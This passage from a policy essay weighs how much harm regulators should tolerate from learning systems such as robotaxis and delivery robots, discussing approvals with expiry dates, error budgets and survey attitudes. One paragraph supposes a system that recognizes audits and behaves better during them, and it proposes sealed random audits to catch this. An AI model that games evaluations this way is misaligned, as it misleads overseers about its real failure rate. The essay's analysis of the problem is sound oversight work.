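So the estimate depends heavily on the assumption that cars need wide use to improve. Waymo's experience suggests that they need less than RAND assumed. Its cars already have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, yet they have driven less than one mile for every 10,000 that Americans drive in a year. A small, closely watched fleet can evidently learn a great deal. Once the cars are that good, though, keeping the fleet small allows many crashes that a larger fleet would prevent.

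RAND's model also assumes that people would use a car that is only slightly safer. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, found that only 11% of Americans surveyed would ride in a car 10% safer than the average driver. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, warn that a lenient policy could backfire, since the cars would still have many crashes and people might overreact. Kalra agrees that a backlash could halt the industry, and says the right threshold is probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. The outcry over Cruise's 2023 crash helped to end its service, but Waymo kept expanding.

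RAND also discloses that Kalra's husband was then president of Nuro, an autonomous vehicle company, and says that he had no influence on the report. Readers can inspect the assumptions and judge the model without relying on this assurance.

The argument is strongest where a system replaces something that already kills many people. A delivery robot that replaces a courier on foot prevents very few deaths, so the main losses from waiting a year for a safer version are money and convenience.

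### An approval with an expiry date

If the council sets a figure above zero, it still has to state the conditions the figure applies to. A failure rate measured on dry streets in June is little evidence of the rate in January. deVadoss (2026) proposes in *Conformance as a Distribution* that an approval should state a maximum failure rate under declared conditions, with a confidence level and an expiry date.

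For example, a company might claim that version 12 of its robot fails on fewer than 5% of deliveries when 70% of them are on dry pavements, 25% on wet ones and 5% on packed snow. An auditor tests 400 deliveries drawn from that mix. At a confidence level of 97.5%, the robot passes if it fails on no more than 11 of them. The approval might last for 50,000 deliveries. If monitoring raises an alarm or the company changes the system, the approval ends early and human couriers take over until a version passes the test.

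This deals well with out-of-date evidence, but it's awkward for a system that keeps learning. The approval covers one frozen configuration, which includes the system's memory as well as its model. A robot that stored a note after every delivery would lose its approval each time. The company would have to collect what the robots had learned and submit it as a new version. Cursor's coding model, which can change every five hours, would need almost five audits a day.

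The declared conditions matter as much as the failure rate. If the audit leaves out some share of the real tasks, the worst-case loss is at least half that share. If 4% of deliveries involve ice and the audit includes none, the worst-case loss is at least two units per 100 deliveries, however thoroughly the auditor tests dry streets. This is essentially Heaven or Hell again, since the council has to guess whether the robot can handle ice.

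A company also has a reason to describe the conditions its system will face as easier than they are. In deVadoss's simulation of 500 deployments, companies that faced no penalty for this told the truth in only 2.4% of cases. Systems that should have failed had a 46% chance of approval without a penalty and a 0.2% chance with a large enough one. The penalty depended on how far the declared conditions differed from the actual ones.

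The system may also recognize the audit and behave better during it. deVadoss proposes drawing the audit from real tasks. The auditor picks a random sample in advance, seals the choice cryptographically and reveals it only afterwards. Suppose the limit is a 5% failure rate, and a system fails on 6% of tasks but recognizes every test and cuts its failures by 60% during it. That system has a 74% chance of passing an ordinary audit and a 0.2% chance of passing a sealed one. However, a sealed audit uses real deliveries to real people, so it can only measure harm that has already happened, which makes it much more suitable for broken parcels than for deaths.

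An overall failure rate can also be acceptable while the rate for one group is too high. Suppose the robot fails 15% of the time for the 1% of customers who live on steep streets, and 2% of the time for everyone else. It would pass an audit of 400 deliveries 85% of the time. To check the limit for that 1% separately, the auditor would need about 31,200 deliveries. The separate limits that Koopman wants are therefore practical to check for large groups such as pedestrians, but checking them for small groups takes far more data.

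All of deVadoss's evidence is synthetic. The formulas follow from their assumptions, but the simulations involve no real AI system or company, so they show only how large the effects could be.

### Why counting failures is not enough

deVadoss also shows that a regulator who counts only failures can end up making matters worse. Suppose a system fails on 2% of tasks, its human fallback fails on 1%, and each failure does one unit of harm. Over 1,000 tasks the system does 20 units of harm and the fallback does 10, so a count of failures always favours withdrawing the system.

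But the fallback may cost more to run. If the extra cost is *f* per task, measured in the same units, withdrawal prevents 10 units of harm and costs 1,000*f*. It increases the total loss whenever

*f* > 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01.

| Extra cost of the fallback per task | Total loss if the system stays | Total loss if the fallback takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.005 | 20 | 15 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 20 |
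| 0.03 | 20 | 40 |

Someone who sees only the number of failures would report the same improvement, from 20 to 10, in every row.

The gap can be just as misleading when the system is much worse than the fallback. In one of deVadoss's simulations, a system's failure rate jumped from 2% to 20% halfway through 2,000 tasks. A monitor detected the change after about 55 tasks on average and switched to a fallback that failed 1% of the time. Failures dropped from 220 to 41, but each task the fallback handled added 0.2 to the loss, so the total loss rose from about 220 to 229.

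The right policy depends on what one unit of harm is. If it's a $50 parcel, the break-even point in the table is 50 cents per delivery, and the city should probably keep the robots if human couriers cost a dollar more. If it's an injury worth $100,000 in compensation, the break-even point is $1,000 per delivery, and the city should stop using the robots.

The calculation also adds together losses that fall on different people. A company's savings on wages don't compensate a pedestrian for a broken hip. Using the total seems fair for harms that people would accept money for, but not for deaths. But using the fallback can also harm the public. If a hospital withdraws an AI system that reads scans, patients may wait longer for a diagnosis, and a count of the system's errors won't include that delay. deVadoss's suggestion that companies report how often they use the fallback, and what losses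 result, is useful whichever way the council does the calculation.

### When a withdrawn system comes back

A company that loses its approval will usually fix the system and apply again. Every audit has some chance of approving a bad version by luck, and these chances add up over repeated applications. deVadoss compares three ways to limit the total chance, each starting from a permitted error of 5%.

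With halving, the permitted chance of a false approval is 2.5% in the first audit, 1.25% in the second, and so on. The total stays below 5% however often the company returns, but the audits soon become almost impossible to pass. A good robot that fails on 2% of deliveries has about an 89% chance of passing the first 400-delivery audit. By the fifteenth, it is allowed only two failures but would normally have about eight, so its chance of passing is about 1%.

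Under a fixed reset, every audit allows the same 5%, as if the company had never applied before. This is simple, but a company can exploit it by applying repeatedly. If its system fails exactly at the limit, the company can have a better than even chance of at least one approval within 14 attempts.

Alpha-investing, which statisticians developed for long series of tests, works more like a bank account. The company starts with a balance of permitted error and stakes part of it on each audit. The balance grows when a version passes and shrinks when one fails. A company that keeps submitting bad versions runs its balance down and faces stricter audits, while one with a good record can keep submitting new versions. The method guarantees, roughly, that no more than 5% of approvals will be false on average.

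deVadoss simulated 24 returns, with an average of 30% of versions failing exactly at the limit.

| Method | Acceptable versions approved | Chance of at least one false approval |
|---|---|---|
| Halving | 21% | 1% |
| Fixed reset | 94% | 23% |
| Alpha-investing | 92% | 34% |

In this simulation, the fixed reset did slightly better than alpha-investing on both counts, but alpha-investing's guarantee also covers companies that submit mostly bad versions. A company could still get around any of these methods by presenting one product as several, so deVadoss suggests giving each company a single budget to divide among its products.

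deVadoss leaves the choice of method to policymakers. A reasonable inference is that it should depend on the harm. Halving makes sense if one false approval could kill people, even though it would shut out most good updates. For scuffed paintwork, it would stop the robots from improving for very little benefit.

### Compared with what?

The council also needs a standard for deciding how large the tolerance should be. The usual standard, the average human, is easy to explain but hard to apply fairly, since a new robotaxi on good roads has advantages over a 20-year-old car in a snowstorm. A licensed human can also be a low standard. Koopman imagines a city where every car drives like an average 18-year-old. Each car would be as good as some drivers legally on the road today, but the city would probably be more dangerous, because most drivers now are older and safer.

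A careful human is a better standard for judging single crashes. Koopman would ask whether a competent professional driver could have avoided the crash, regardless of who was to blame. If another car runs a red light and the robotaxi has time to stop but doesn't, it fails the test. This test doesn't require hundreds of millions of miles of data. But the council can't use it to decide how many failures to accept, and human skill isn't a useful comparison for faults such as three sensors failing at once.

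A new system is often best compared with whatever it replaces. Someone who takes a robotaxi might otherwise have taken a bus, which is safer per passenger than a human-driven car. Cheap robotaxis could also add traffic. If they cut the risk per mile by 20% but people travel 30% further, total harm rises by 4%. Koopman therefore prefers to count harm per head of population in the long run.

A fixed failure rate avoids arguments about whom to compare the system with. *Derivation of harmonised high-level safety requirements for self-driving cars using railway experience* adapts the failure rates that European railways use, and Bajaj proposes limits for AI software in general. Bajaj would allow one weighted failure per 1,000 requests for decisions such as credit or medical triage, five for customer service, 20 for internal tools and 100 for experiments. Failures are weighted by severity, so a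 critical failure counts as three and a low-severity one as half.

These limits are more generous than they look. A system that makes 100,000 credit decisions a month could have 33 critical failures every month and stay within its limit. With one critical and one serious failure, it would have used 5% of its budget. Bajaj's example gives 50%, which doesn't match the formula. The weights also count one critical failure the same as six trivial ones, which is hard to defend if the critical failure is a missed heart attack.

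If only the rate of harm is fixed, a fleet may also do more and more harm as it grows. A budget limits the total harm over a period. Software engineers already use error budgets for online services. A service that must be available 99.9% of the time can be down for about 43 minutes a month, and the team stops making risky changes once those minutes are used up. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) extends the idea to the quality of an AI agent's decisions, and proposes reducing the agent's autonomy as its budget runs out. A delivery fleet that had used half its monthly allowance of damaged gates might have to slow down near gates, and one that had used all of it might have to stop trying new routes.

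A harm budget seems the best fit for a learning system, because it limits exploration before the harm grows too large. The size of the budget could then be based on the system being replaced. But the budget can only include harm that somebody notices, so the silent failures Bajaj describes are a serious problem.

### What people say they would accept

In surveys, people usually want machines to be much safer than humans. Liu, Wang and Vincent asked people in China and South Korea which risks they would accept from human-driven and self-driving cars. For deaths, the answers implied that self-driving cars should be four to five times as safe. For property damage, the figure was 3.5 in both countries, and for injuries it was 2.4 in China and 4.0 in South Korea.

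Part of the reason is that people overrate their own driving. Shariff and colleagues asked 1,745 Americans what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and the median answer was 66%. To someone who believes this, a car 10% safer than average seems more dangerous than driving themselves. People also trust machines less than human drivers at the same level of safety. In the same survey, they were more willing to ride with a human driver who was 75% or 90% safer than average than in an equally safe self-driving car.

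Medicine shows a similar pattern, with some exceptions. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* reports an informal poll at a morning meeting in a Danish hospital, where 44 staff accepted mistakes in 11.3% of knee X-ray reports by humans and 6.8% of those by AI. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, patients cared much more about the error rate and a second check than about whether a human or an AI made the decision.

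In *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, a Swedish interview study, participants forgave a radiologist's missed cancer more easily than an AI's. Two pointed out that an AI's errors could be systematic. A tired radiologist might miss a few cancers in a day, but a fault in a widely used program could cause it to miss the same kind of cancer in every hospital that uses it. This is a good reason to be less tolerant of failures shared by many copies of a system, even if the average error rate is the same.

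Other reactions are harder to turn into policy. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) found that participants rated a flawless system at about 95 out of 100, and one that missed barely visible people at around 70. According to hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream*, 32% of respondents in a recent American poll said they would choose a human driver even if robotaxis were cheaper and guaranteed to be safe, so even a limit of zero harm would not satisfy them.

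The risks people say they would accept also differ sharply from the risks they live with. By the same method, half of the South Koreans surveyed would accept human-driven cars only if the death rate were an eighth of what it is. The council can use surveys to learn how people are likely to react and which harms they mind most, but if it took the answers literally, it would have to rule out ordinary driving.

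### Matching the tolerance to the harm

These arguments suggest that the amount of harm allowed should depend on how severe the harm is and whether anyone can repair it. Wildavsky's distinction between dangers to prevent and dangers to recover from supports this, as do the severity weights in Bajaj's budgets. The full arrangement below is an inference from several sources, none of which proposes all of it.

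| Type of harm | Example | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Severe and irreparable | Pushing a pedestrian into traffic | No learning by trial |
| Minor but irreparable | Throwing away the only print of a photograph | Ask first, or leave it alone |
| Serious but repairable | Smashing a bus shelter | A small budget, and a pause after each incident |
| Minor and repairable | Scuffing a gate | A larger budget that can pay for exploration |
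| None, but a near miss | Braking just short of a bus shelter | Compulsory reports, with no charge to the budget |

"No learning by trial" means that a system must not try an action to find out whether it kills someone. The system must get that knowledge another way, and the remaining risk of ordinary service must meet one of the yardsticks above. The rule does not guarantee that there will be no deaths, because a large enough fleet will eventually be involved in one, however carefully it drives. Following the rule also means the system will miss some good options, as the worn device's controller did.

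When harm is repairable, a system that causes less of it than the one it replaces can be allowed to cause some more while it explores. Say human couriers damage ten gates per million deliveries and the robots damage four in routine service. The council could let the robots damage up to six more per million while they learn, and residents as a whole would be no worse off. It would also have to make sure the extra damage wasn't concentrated on one street.

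Near misses provide much of the same information as accidents without the damage. Kroll and colleagues recommend that organizations examine themselves critically after near misses as well as violations. If near misses counted toward the limit on harm, companies would have a reason to stop recording them, so it seems better to penalize only the failure to report them.

Compensation could partly answer the objection that harm falls on people who gain nothing. It's fairly simple when the harm can be repaired. Bajaj describes how a tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot told a grieving passenger about a refund policy that didn't exist, and in a case like that money can cover the whole loss. It does much less for a severe injury. According to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026), the pedestrian whom the Cruise car dragged received a settlement of roughly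 $10 million, but the money didn't undo her injuries. A rich company might also treat payments as an ordinary cost, so the limits are still needed alongside compensation. deVadoss's expiry date could help victims in court, since a company that kept running a system after its approval lapsed would have broken a duty that it had put on file itself.

The amount of harm allowed should also fall as knowledge grows. A company whose robot goes through a bus shelter learns something about glass that its software evidently didn't allow for, but by the tenth such crash it has failed to use what it knew. The council could therefore keep a modest allowance for new kinds of repairable harm and reduce it sharply for each kind once somebody has reported it. Otherwise a company could keep using its allowance on mistakes that teach it nothing.

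The weakness of this rule is that a company might avoid finding out about dangers to keep the larger allowance. The council could address that by counting the dangers a competent operator should have known about, including those in competitors' published reports. Coco would then have had two days to learn from Serve's accident before its own robot hit a shelter. Two days is probably too short for a software update, but it's long enough to tell the robots to slow down near glass.
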